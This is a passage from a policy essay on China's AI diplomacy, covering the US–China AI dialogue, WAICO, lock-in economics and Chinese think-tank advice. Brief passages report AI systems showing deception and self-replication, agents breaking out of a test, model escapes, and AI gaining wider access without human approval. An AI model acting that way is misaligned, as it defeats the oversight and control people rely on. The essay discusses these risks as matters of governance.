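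The rest of Qing Yuan's essay makes the warning harder to interpret. The warning takes up one sentence, at the end of a paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and the remark that no single country can cope applies to all of these. Qing Yuan complains at greater length about export controls and small circles of countries. To build trust, the essay recommends starting with cooperation on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It mentions joint risk assessment only as one of the kinds of cooperation that distrust between major powers has made difficult.

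Weather forecasting seems less urgent than other work for a government that believes AI might threaten human survival. The passage is consistent with two explanations: Qing Yuan may be sincere about the risk but expect slow progress because rivals can agree on little, or may be using a frightening risk to promote projects that China already wanted.

### Scientists who argue for safety cooperation

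Several senior Chinese scientists have accepted for years that humans could lose control of AI. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Its lead authors included Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan were also authors. All three are at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

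Xue heads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI (Tsinghua AIIG), and Yao chairs its academic committee. The institute has written that highly autonomous AI already shows tendencies towards deception and self-replication. It considers alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) a necessary condition for using such AI.

Other Chinese experts work directly with Americans. Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019 (Tsinghua CISS, 2026). In CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a participant in US–China expert discussions describes an agenda covering loss of control, cyber threats, biological risks, shared terminology and confidence-building measures. The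 participant says many experts on both sides have similar concerns and increasingly recognize that some risks are "simply too large for any country to handle independently".

Chinese experts do not all agree. Dong Ting argues in an article for Tsinghua CISS that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's products and presents its companies as essential partners in controlling them. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, want global cooperation on AI safety but warn against copying the nuclear model. They think AI differs too much from nuclear technology and that a Cold War frame leaves out every country except the two largest.

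The evidence that leaders listen to the worried scientists is indirect. In January 2026 *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a dialogue on superintelligence with Zeng Yi, who runs an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. Xi later adopted the term "loss of control", which the scientists had been using.

The experts' agenda also overlaps somewhat with the official one. In October 2026 Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a state-media account that often comments on relations with the United States, suggested subjects for the next government talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026). It first suggested agreeing on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to "severe loss of control" (严重失控). It then suggested deciding which incidents each side must report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to do so. These suggestions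 are close to the terminology and confidence-building measures of the unofficial talks, and the account had interviewed a core participant in such talks for the article.

The overlap could exist because scientists persuaded officials, or because officials, who have an interest in what Chinese participants tell foreigners, helped choose the subjects. Both explanations may be partly right, and nobody outside the leadership can say which is closer to the truth. Either way, Chinese negotiators can consult people who understand the technical problem.

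### The dialogue with the United States

When Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their teams had already discussed AI during economic consultations a few days earlier. This probably explains why China called the planned November meeting the "next round".

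The two governments described the agreement differently. The Chinese column below draws on Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), and the American column draws on Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) compares the two governments' agendas.

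| | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | China–US AI Dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of AI | Risks and benefits of SI |
| Channel | For AI-related incidents | For SI incidents |
| Next meeting | In November | By November |
| Tasks made public beforehand | None in the official summary | Checks on advanced models before release; human authority over important decisions |

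The American name probably does not mean that the two countries had agreed to discuss exactly the danger in Qing Yuan's essay. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, as Berkowitz explains. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement used "artificial intelligence".

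An incident channel could provide evidence that China wants to cooperate on AI safety. If a Chinese model escaped from its developers and Beijing told Washington at once, it would be revealing a weakness to its main rival, which a government interested only in prestige would prefer to hide. Agreeing to have a channel demands very little of Beijing by comparison. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert.

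Trump accepted the same channel, though he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). So a leader can evidently agree to the channel without wanting strict limits on AI. The channel was part of a larger package that included military crisis communications and a two-month extension of the trade truce. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability between the countries more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). China may have wanted calmer relations in general and found AI a convenient subject.

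On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US-China AI dialogue to include an exchange of testing methods, and that the countries had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese officials were less forthcoming. When reporters asked in October when the first meeting would be, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred them to the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reported that Mao objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" on 16 November, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI.

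The two presidents then met in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. According to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), Trump told the foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

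Xi's position was more safety-minded than Trump's, but Trump's opposition also meant that Xi could call for international control of AI with little risk that the United States would accept and ask China to open its own laboratories. A concrete American offer would have revealed more about Chinese intentions than the speeches did.

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. On 24 November, Caixin published Gilad Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) and still described the round as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a meeting or any result by early December. A short delay in arranging talks would be normal, but so far the two governments have only agreed to talk and to build a channel.

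### What Chinese writers mean by "control"

Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders worry about alignment in the way international safety researchers do. "Control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Taking Wen Ping's July essay at face value, Arcesati thinks the party may be leaning towards a broad idea of human control that covers judgement, subjectivity and power, while Western debates emphasize the existential risks of superintelligence. Arcesati also leaves open whether reported plans to restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models come from fear of misaligned AI or of leaking technology and know-how.

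Much Chinese writing supports this doubt. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), by Yang Jianlei, appeared in the party journal *Hongqi Wengao* in June. It uses "controllable" to mean free of dependence on foreign suppliers and treats panic about machines replacing humans as a misunderstanding of the technology. On the day *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's warning, a website run by the party newspaper *Guangming Daily* carried a *Beijing Daily* article with nearly the opposite view. That article, Gu Bochong's *以人驭技，坚守人工智能时代人的主体性* (2026), describes AI as a passive tool that cannot choose its own direction. If the leadership has settled on a view of runaway AI, it has not made the party press adopt it.

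The doubt is much more justified for some words than for others. "Controllable" on its own could have any of the meanings Arcesati lists. "Loss of control" in Xi's speech is narrower, though a listener could still take it to include social disorder caused by AI. Zhong Yan's account of agents breaking out of a test, Yuyuan Tantian's proposal to report model escapes and Qing Yuan's sentence about AI developing its own goals can hardly be read as being about censorship or data protection. Yuyuan Tantian and Qing Yuan both published after Arcesati wrote.

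Chinese official media discuss misaligned AI, and some of their writers understand the idea well. The texts are much weaker evidence of how far Xi and his colleagues share the fear, or how they would rank it against growth, political stability and competition with the United States. Party writers present these aims as compatible, so their essays seldom show which would take priority. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, noted that Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in the same speech, even though the risks of releasing such models grow with their power. Arcesati suggests watching whether signals like Xi's speech lead to faster technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry. More research on how to keep models under control would be hard to explain if Chinese leaders cared only about political control.

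## The view that development and markets drive the diplomacy

The Chinese government says poorer countries lack access to AI and a say in how it is governed, and that China is helping them gain both. Many outside analysts accept that some of this help is real but think China also expects a commercial return. The two accounts are hard to separate, because the same training course or cheap model can help a poor country and win a Chinese company a customer.

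### Public goods for poorer countries

Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI affairs at China's Foreign Ministry, told foreign participants at a Shanghai workshop that AI should not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai*, 2025). In his July speech at WAIC, Xi warned against "new historical injustice in AI" and presented China as a provider of "international public goods" (*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, 2026).

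Economists call something a public good if using it leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Chinese officials use the phrase more loosely, for almost anything China offers other countries. Xi's list of public goods included the 2023 initiative, the UN resolution, the capacity-building plan and WAICO. A training place doesn't meet the economists' definition, because only one official can fill it, but an open-weight model comes much closer.

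Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said at a briefing on 26 October that every country should acquire the underlying ability to develop AI independently (外交部, 2026). Guo also summarized China's new progress report on capacity building, which treats access to technology as the starting point and independent development as the goal. A country that reached this goal could stop buying from China.

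Ren Xiao, a professor of international politics at Fudan University, wrote *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance* (2025) for foreign readers. Ren argues that open-source models such as DeepSeek-R1 help break a "winner-take-all situation" in high technology, and that the major powers have a responsibility to narrow the gap between countries. Ren also thinks that an AI organization in Shanghai would give China a leading role in multilateral cooperation, so even in this sympathetic account, China gains standing from its generosity.

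The complaint about exclusion appeals to many countries. More than 140 co-sponsored China's 2024 UN resolution, according to *Guangming Daily*. In the CEIAS collection, Veronika Blablová suggests that China might look like the steadier partner because American policy has changed rapidly, including through brief export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina says offers of inclusion probably matter most to leaders of countries without frontier AI laboratories, which is most of the world.

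### Winning third countries first

Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with officials at China's planning agency and Foreign Ministry, makes a much blunter argument for courting the same countries. In *China's AI Strategy*, an essay from September 2025, Di expects data and cash flow to decide the contest between American and Chinese AI. More than six billion people live outside the two countries, and Di thinks whichever side's systems use their data and earn money from them will improve faster.

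Di therefore wants China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to spread its AI abroad, from self-driving cars and medical diagnosis to military systems. Di says China should secure these markets at the lowest possible cost, "even at a loss if necessary", and compares the approach to Mao Zedong's civil war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", which meant building strength in rural areas before attacking the cities.

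Jun Wu, also at Fudan, describes a similar cycle in more neutral terms in *From innovation to deployment* (2025). Wu argues that China treats AI as infrastructure to be deployed widely, and that each use produces data and practical experience for improving the technology. On this view, China's 2025 action plan extends abroad what the country already does at home.

Chinese industry has more immediate reasons to look abroad. The Digital Silk Road is the digital part of China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, identifies surplus capacity in China's high-tech industries as one of its main economic drivers in *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026). These industries made more than domestic buyers could absorb, and security concerns closed some rich markets to them. Huawei and ZTE, which make telecommunications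 equipment, rely heavily on foreign sales, and Huawei earned about $5.8 billion in Africa in 2019, while the big e-commerce companies still make most of their money in China.

Official plans address many of the same subjects as Di's advice. In July 2026 the planning agency published an AI cooperation plan with measures on data, computing power, open source, applications and talent, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). But a government that cared only about development would probably choose similar subjects, so the overlap does not show that officials shared Di's aims.

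### How a customer becomes tied to a supplier

A digital service depends on a stack of technology layers, with networks and chips at the bottom, followed by cloud computing, models and applications. Thibaut argues that buying one Chinese layer makes buying the next more attractive, until changing supplier becomes expensive, a situation economists call lock-in.

Suppose a health ministry sends staff to a seminar in China, where they practise on a free Chinese model. Back home they need somewhere to run it, and a Chinese cloud company makes the cheapest offer. This is plausible because Thibaut reports that such companies commonly list prices 20–40% below American ones in Southeast Asia. The ministry's engineers adapt their software to the Chinese chips in the data centre. A regional cooperation centre then introduces a Chinese company whose diagnostic software already works with this setup.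 An American or Indian product might be as good, but the ministry would have to pay to adapt it, partly because exported systems carry their own technical standards.

Whether the ministry can afford to leave depends on a simple comparison:

yearly saving from a new supplier × years of use > cost of switching

In an invented example, a ministry can buy cloud services from an American company for $1 million a year or from a Chinese company for $700,000, and it chooses the Chinese company. After three years, switching would cost $600,000: $200,000 to move data, $300,000 to rewrite software for other chips and $100,000 to retrain staff. If the ministry expects to use the replacement for three years, that adds $200,000 a year to the price of switching. The Chinese company can therefore raise its price to almost $1.2 million a year before the ministry would save money by leaving.

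Over the first three years, the Chinese company charged $900,000 less than its rival, so at an extra $200,000 a year it needs another four and a half years to make up the difference. State subsidies or cheap credit would make the wait easier, and Thibaut notes that Huawei has received tens of billions of dollars in state support.

Writing for DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China applies this reasoning to the diplomacy itself, calling WAICO both a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a way to push the Global South onto China's AI stack. Schaefer writes that the popularity of Chinese open-source tools gives Beijing a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency". Schaefer thinks the offer is better than most that China has made in technology governance, but wants to see a broader range of countries join before calling it a success.

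### Why open weights earn little and bind loosely

The models themselves are the weakest part of the commercial case. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, accepts in the CEIAS collection that open weights can spread Chinese models quickly and erode American companies' pricing power. They also erode Chinese companies' pricing power, because if a developer charges much for running its own model, another company can download the weights and offer the same service for less. Fierce competition inside China already squeezes profits, and García Herrero warns that the companies expected to fulfil Beijing's ambitions may lack the money to keep going.

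Releasing an open-weight model makes commercial sense mainly as a way to sell something else, such as cloud services, chips, phones or support. It can also make sense to a government that values wide use more than profit, though the companies then bear much of the cost. Schaefer notes that because larger models are expensive to train, companies have a growing reason to stop releasing weights.

Open weights also make lock-in harder. A ministry that downloads a model can run it on its own machines, adapt it and keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt. Even if Beijing limited future exports of model weights, it could not take back the copies already abroad. Switching models might cost this ministry $60,000 in testing and adjustment, again an invented figure, so a replacement would need to save only $20,000 a year to cover that cost in three years. Di's argument about data has the same weakness,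 because a model running on a foreign ministry's computers need not send data to China.

Many users in poorer countries do not have the hardware to run a large model and will rent access to one from a cloud company. A downloaded model also becomes outdated quickly, so its users need someone to release a better one. If only Chinese companies offer cheap and capable open models, users will keep returning to them even though they are free to switch. Schaefer's prediction of dependency rests partly on the lack of cheap, open American alternatives, and it would be much weaker if American companies released some.

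The lock-in argument is therefore much stronger for networks, data centres and chips than for models, because replacing a national network is harder than downloading a different model. According to Thibaut, Huawei had built around 70% of Africa's 4G networks by 2021. But it won that position well before China began its AI diplomacy.

### What China has promised and delivered

Older figures support Blablová's view of WAICO as mostly an "institutionalized container" for existing projects. Thibaut cites a dataset by the research groups RAND and AidData that counts 155 Chinese-financed projects using or enabling AI in 65 low- and middle-income countries between 2000 and 2017. The projects were worth $4.5 billion in total, or about $29 million each on average, and all of them predate the 2023 initiative.

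Companies have also attached diplomatic labels to business they would have done anyway. Tencent and Alibaba presented existing investments in Southeast Asia as Digital Silk Road projects to gain political support. Such cases show companies using the diplomacy, but not that commerce caused it.

Xi's July promises are specific enough to check. He pledged 5,000 training places over five years, an average of 1,000 a year. Xinhua reported that China held a first seminar under the pledge at Peking University from 7 to 12 September, less than two months after the speech. The Foreign Ministry did not say how many people attended.

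Earlier programmes were small. China's "group of friends" at the UN held four open meetings and three workshops in China over two years, for nearly 200 representatives in all, according to CNIPA's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI*, a report on the group's meeting in May 2026. That is roughly a tenth of the places per year that Xi promised, although the new places may include other kinds of course. Even 5,000 places is a modest number for the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN. An equal split would give each country about 37, or seven or eight a year.

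China does not appear to have announced the opening of any of the six regional cooperation centres under the July pledge by early December. Four and a half months is a short time to build one, and Xi's promise to "develop" the centres could also mean expanding existing ones.

WAICO's finances are equally unclear. Blablová wrote in August that little was known about its funding, and the ratification decision in November gave no sum. Neither China nor the organization seems to have published a budget since. The amount would matter less than who pays and what the money buys. Chinese funding for computing centres that could use only Chinese equipment would support the commercial reading, while grants that members could spend with any supplier would better fit the official account.

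Wu, who is broadly favourable to China's approach, wrote in 2025 that its promises of inclusion "lack operational substance" and that its commitments on sharing data and technology had no concrete mechanisms. The September seminar is a small improvement. Knowing what the participants learned would be more informative, because a course on testing and adapting any open model builds the independence that Guo described, while one on a single company's products builds a market for them.

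### Customers and votes

The commercial and influence readings imply different patterns of Chinese spending. A government looking for customers would favour populous or rich countries, while one looking for support at the UN would care about votes, and the tiny island state of Dominica has one vote in the General Assembly, the same as Indonesia. Dividing the 5,000 places evenly would give the two countries about 37 each, whereas dividing them by population would give Indonesia more than 200 and Dominica none.

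WAICO's membership fits both readings. Indonesia, Brazil and Vietnam are large markets, while Dominica, Lesotho and Togo offer few sales. Chinese companies evidently do not need a government to join WAICO before they can sell to it, which counts somewhat against the idea that China founded the organization mainly to find customers. Thibaut's examples of recent deals include a $207 million venture between the AI company SenseTime and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, ZTE's agreements with the Thai government and a Huawei smart-city agreement in Bangladesh. None of these countries is among WAICO's 37 known signatories.

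Spending on customers may also win their governments' votes at the UN. Thibaut cites a study by Damian Raess, Wanlin Ren and Patrick Wagner, which examined Chinese state finance on largely commercial terms. Countries that received more of it voted more closely with China in the General Assembly, and the relationship was especially strong among democracies. The money may have changed their votes, but friendly governments may also have been more willing to borrow. Another study that Thibaut cites found that Latin American countries whose UN votes differed from those of the United States were more inclined to take Chinese loans.

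Di's strategy makes the comparison harder still, because a government willing to lose money for years to win users will spend in places where nobody can yet pay, and from outside this looks much like buying goodwill. The difference between seeking users and seeking goodwill should show in very small states, which have a vote but neither many users nor much data, and in rich countries that buy Chinese technology but rarely side with China at the UN. The nationalities of the people who fill the 5,000 places and the 30 countries chosen for the weather-warning system will be better evidence than the membership list, because China has much more say over them.

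## What Chinese scholars and think tanks advise

Diplomats seldom explain what China hopes to gain from a proposal, because foreign governments are listening. Specialists writing in Chinese for officials and colleagues have more reason to explain it, since advice is more persuasive when readers can see how they would benefit. Their writing is good evidence of which aims well-connected Chinese experts consider sensible and where they disagree, but weaker evidence of what the leadership has decided.

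### A plan for both rivalry and cooperation

In October 2023 the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a city government think tank, published *建构人工智能发展的国际规则*, a report on building international rules for AI. In it, Lu Chuanying, Tian Li, Feng Shuai and four colleagues (2023) urged China to put forward its own plan and strive for "the leading role in making international rules" (国际规则建构的主导权). They thought the race to regulate AI had only just begun, so China had a chance to move first.

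Lu and colleagues believed that Western governments wanted the same thing, and accused the United States, Britain and the Netherlands of trying to monopolize control of the rules. They were especially suspicious of the AI safety summit that Britain was about to hold at Bletchley Park. Britain presented it as a way to coordinate responses to risk, but they thought its real aims were to strengthen joint Anglo-American leadership in future technology and to establish an international regulator in London, which would give Britain discourse power over AI rules.

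Tsinghua CISS worked on the report with SIIS and a Peking University centre. It announced the Chinese and English editions on 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit. China had sent a delegation to the summit and endorsed its declaration.

In the same chapter that calls for a leading role, Lu and colleagues propose regular talks on AI safety and stability with the United States and with Britain, whose motives they had just questioned. They also want China to talk to Europe and Japan to seek consensus and prevent misjudgement. They complain that a Western geopolitical agenda limited a 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague, because the organizers had not invited Russia. But later they cite the statement that China, the United States and dozens of other countries signed there as a sign that making rules is worthwhile despite the rivalry.

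The plan would make the UN the main forum and development the key goal, with stable relations between the great powers as the "basic guarantee". China would find out what developing countries want from AI rules, combine their concerns with its own position and speak for both. It would try out projects in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, which the authors call markets with potential. Chinese AI companies would become the main force in rule-making. This advice fits poorly with Michael Caster's view that China wants to leave the discussions to governments alone.

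The paper also discusses alignment, human oversight of advanced systems and tests for dangerous capabilities, so its authors were familiar with the technical safety debate. But they insist that China's domestic rules must not sacrifice technological progress.

Supporters of all three readings of China's motives can therefore cite this one report. Its call for a leading role sounds like a plan for dominance if quoted without the stability talks, which on their own sound like a plea for cooperation, but the authors evidently saw no contradiction between the two.

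### Lu Chuanying on WAICO

Lu moved to Tongji University and in July 2026 wrote a short comment for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* on why China had proposed WAICO. *中国为什么倡议成立世界人工智能合作组织？* (2026) describes WAICO as a response to the Global South's demand for capacity building. Lu says China offers a path of open-source development and lightweight models, and contrasts it with Western closed systems, technological control and monopoly. Lightweight models need less computing power, so they suit countries with few data centres.

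The comment does not mention discourse power, but if a regulator in London would have given Britain discourse power, an organization in Shanghai could presumably do the same for China. The distinction is defensible, because WAICO has no known regulatory powers and invites every country to join. The comparison is also imperfect, because seven people wrote the 2023 report, so the passage on Britain may not be Lu's, and a newspaper comment celebrating a new organization has little room to discuss strategy. It is still a reason to read such writing with caution, since specialists in any country tend to look for strategic motives in other governments' institutions and to explain their own government's institutions by their stated purpose.

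### How much to invest in developing countries

Chinese specialists broadly agree that China should work with both developing countries and the great powers, but disagree about which deserves more effort. Several set out their views in the first issue of *Global AI Innovative Governance*, a publication launched in June 2026 by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026).

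Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the doctoral student Zhang Mengxi expect Western governments to tighten controls on chips and advanced models, compete with China for markets and standards in the Global South, and hold "limited safety dialogue" on catastrophic risks and nuclear stability. *Research Trends of Artificial Intelligence Governance by Think Tanks in the West* (Lang and Zhang, 2026) draws on 911 publications on AI that six American think tanks and Bruegel issued between January 2023 and April 2026. Nearly half (47%) dealt mainly with great-power competition or military matters, and only 10% with international cooperation and global governance. Given their forecast, Lang and Zhang focus their advice to China on developing countries. They want it to share its governance experience through the digital part of the Belt and Road programme and expand the global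 influence of its technology and rules.

Han Yonghui and two colleagues at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies are more hopeful about the West. In *人工智能全球治理的现状、困境和中国路径* (Han, Zhou and Xu, 2025), they criticize American technology restrictions as sharply as most Chinese authors do, but also advise more dialogue with developed countries on AI safety and ethics so that China can learn from their best approaches. They suggest a special fund for developing countries to support AI governance projects and research.

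Scholars also disagree about what the help is for. Yao Xu, secretary-general of the Fudan centre, led the team that wrote *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026) for the July conference at which Xi promised 5,000 training places. Yao and colleagues argue that useful cooperation must go beyond selling equipment, giving access to platforms and running short courses. They want partners to build their own computing infrastructure, language models and safety testing, and warn against "new forms of technological dependency". Di Dongsheng, by contrast, wanted China to capture foreign markets even at a loss. If Chinese aid followed Yao's advice, the foreign customers Di wanted to win would find it much easier to stop using Chinese technology.

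Cai Cuihong, a Fudan professor and the centre's deputy director, has questioned whether the Global South is a single partner. *Global AI Governance* (Cai, 2025), an article for foreign readers, describes developing countries as structurally disadvantaged in making rules and getting technology, and presents China's approach as an alternative for them. In *分化的南方* ("The Divided South"), a Chinese report published in July 2026, Cai and Guan Hang argue that unequal access to chips, capital and influence has split these countries. They sort them by their capacity to govern AI and the kind of norms they prefer. A country with its own AI companies may want investment and access to chips, while one with hardly any data centres first needs somewhere to run a model. If Cai and Guan are right, a single offer to the Global South will suit some members of WAICO much better than others.

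Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026), in *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对*, discuss "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a state directs to keep its independence. Their main examples are Brazil and Indonesia, both founding members. They recommend that China help such countries run open-source models locally, and that it unite the Global South to increase its participation and discourse power. But a government that wants independence from American companies will probably be wary of depending on Chinese ones too.

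### How seriously to take extreme risks

The most detailed proposals on catastrophic risk come from Li Yan, who heads the science, technology and cyber security institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). Foreign analysts generally regard CICIR as part of the Ministry of State Security. Worry in China about runaway AI therefore extends beyond computer scientists.

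In *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Li Yan (2026) calls on the international community to "discard wishful thinking and myopic competition" and accept that advanced models may bring uncontrollable risks. Li Yan proposes two thresholds. A system crosses a red line if there is a credible way it could cause mass deaths, the collapse of society, the paralysis of critical infrastructure or a threat to human existence. Its developers would have to stop research and deployment at once, and a third party would verify the situation. Models with unexpected abilities or a tendency to overstep their limits would cross a yellow line and face a full assessment, closer monitoring and restrictions on use. A separate list of prohibitions includes AI that copies itself, improves itself or gains wider access to computer systems without human approval.

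A red line of this kind could slow China's AI development, because China has some of the world's most advanced models and would have to halt work on any that crossed it. Accepting that sacrifice and letting outsiders verify compliance would be a credible sign that the government is concerned about safety. Li Yan does not say who the third party would be or who would decide that a model had crossed the line. The appeal is addressed to all countries and does not ask China to go first.

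For the near term, Li Yan recommends easier subjects, such as shared warnings, methods of testing large models and joint responses to AI-enabled cyberattacks. These are more closely related to frontier AI than the weather warnings and disaster relief that Qing Yuan suggested in *Qiushi*.

Other specialists give extreme risks less attention. Han and colleagues worry mainly about data leaks, biased algorithms and incompatible national rules. Yao and colleagues call security risks a "bottom-line issue" but find that development has become the central theme of national AI policies. They note that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes, and that the international summits in Paris and India moved away from safety. China could take this as a reason to fill the gap or to leave it. Yao's team favours seeking common ground on development and drawing clear red lines on security,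 which is similar to Li Yan's position with the emphasis reversed.

Some articles on AI "safety" contain little or nothing about safety itself. In *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (2025), Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan, who work at a school of Marxism in Chengdu, organize the whole subject under the four headings of Xi's view of global security: common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable. They conclude that China has produced a "scientific plan" (科学方案) for AI safety. The article is good evidence of how scholars fit a new subject into official vocabulary, but it reveals little about whether anyone fears losing control of AI.

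### Whether new organizations help

Six months before China proposed WAICO, Han and colleagues argued that AI governance was already poorly coordinated. UNESCO dealt with ethics but did little on technical standards, and the World Intellectual Property Organization could not handle ethics. The bodies that write technical standards had no common definitions of "fairness" or "safety". Citing a UN report, they noted that seven rich countries took part in all seven of the main AI initiatives outside the UN, while 118 countries took part in none. They recommended reforming how members take part in existing organizations and giving developing countries more votes and a stronger voice there, but did not recommend creating a new one.

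Li Yan proposes a more flexible solution, in which "small cooperation" drives "large mechanisms". Countries that already agree would form a "core governance circle", share information, test models together and coordinate emergency responses. Others would join as they saw results. This is practical, but awkward for Chinese diplomats who condemn American small circles. Li Yan could reply that the core group is meant to grow and that the UN would keep its leading role, but American officials could say something similar about many of their own groups.

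Feng Shuai, who had also worked on the 2023 report, and the graduate student Zhang Tianyu examined existing international organizations in *Research on the Role and Strategies of International Organizations* (2026). They find these organizations irreplaceable but hampered by weak execution, conflicting interests and concentrated resources. They recommend "institutional integration and innovation", which could cover both merging old bodies and creating new ones.

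Yao and colleagues present WAICO as a platform for the Global South and cite a BRICS declaration against duplication in AI governance. These positions are compatible if WAICO mostly trains people and runs projects while the UN negotiates principles. However, the RCC's list of WAICO's functions includes harmonizing technical standards, which other bodies already do.

Chinese specialists know that some people abroad are suspicious of WAICO. In *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua's CISS, Yao and George Chen discussed whether Americans see it as "a geopolitical instrument or a multilateral public good". Discussing that suspicion is much safer for a Chinese scholar than endorsing it. Once Xi had backed the organization, few people at state-funded institutes had much to gain by arguing in print that it duplicated the UN's work.

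### Official ties

Many of these authors have close official ties. SIIS says its purpose is to serve the decision-making of the party and government, and its tasks include raising China's international discourse power. CISS at Tsinghua, whose founding director is the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, aims to advise on policy and explain Chinese positions abroad. Fudan's president, Jin Li, writes in the first issue of the Fudan centre's publication that the centre has "strong support from the Shanghai Municipal Government". According to CGTN's note on Chen Zhimin (2026), the centre's executive director, it was launched at the opening of the 2025 WAIC. Cai's home institute at Fudan is one of the Foreign Ministry's key partners for policy research from 2025 to 2027.

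A scholar who advises the Foreign Ministry has a better idea of what officials want, but also more to lose by criticizing the ministry. Chinese think tanks also send officials internal reports, so sensitive advice may never appear in public.

SIIS, Fudan and Tongji are all in Shanghai, which hosts both WAIC and the new WAICO. Scholars there who praise WAICO may be reflecting the city's interests as well as Beijing's.

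Research grants influence the questions scholars ask. A national social science grant for a project on AI governance and "China's participation pathways" funded Feng and Zhang's article. One of the grants behind Han's article was for research on changes in global industry and "China's response" (中国应对). A scholar funded to find a Chinese path will almost certainly end by proposing one, so the call for China to do more abroad that closes so many of these articles is partly a convention.

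Censorship also limits what scholars can publish. The first page of Han's article carries a notice that its contents must comply with China's publishing regulations, which forbid material that harms the country's security, honour or interests. Scholars can still disagree about methods and priorities, as these authors do, but someone who thought the party's own wish for control was the main obstacle to AI cooperation could hardly say so in a Chinese journal. Readers therefore cannot tell from the absence of that argument how many specialists believe it.

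These sources are also less independent than they look. In November 2024, 15 institutions jointly launched the *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, including the current employers of Li Yan, Cai, Lu and Lang: CICIR, Fudan, Tongji and Lang's institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. If these four repeat a phrase from an official speech, that adds little evidence beyond the speech itself.

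### Comparing the advice with what China did

The 2023 report does not mention the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced the month the report was published, so it was probably finished before the announcement. That would make its advice more useful than praise written after the policy was announced. China later did much of what the report proposed. It took a resolution on capacity building to the UN in 2024, courted developing countries, and agreed to a dialogue with the United States in 2026.

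The match does not prove that officials followed the advice. China had already presented five principles for AI to the UN Security Council in July 2023, and the authors list and praise them, so scholars and diplomats may have been following the same official line. The match is also incomplete, because neither the 2023 report nor Han's article recommended a new organization based in China. Anyone relying on them to predict Chinese policy would have missed WAICO, China's most ambitious proposal.

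A specialist's advice is therefore reasonable evidence that an aim is respectable in policy circles. When specialists disagree, as they do over dependency and extreme risks, the government has probably not imposed a detailed position on them. The most interesting advice would require China to give something up, such as Li Yan's automatic halt to research, because an author has little reason to include it for show. Even this advice is evidence only of what the author thinks or feels free to propose, and only the government can turn it into a commitment.

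### What foreigners translate

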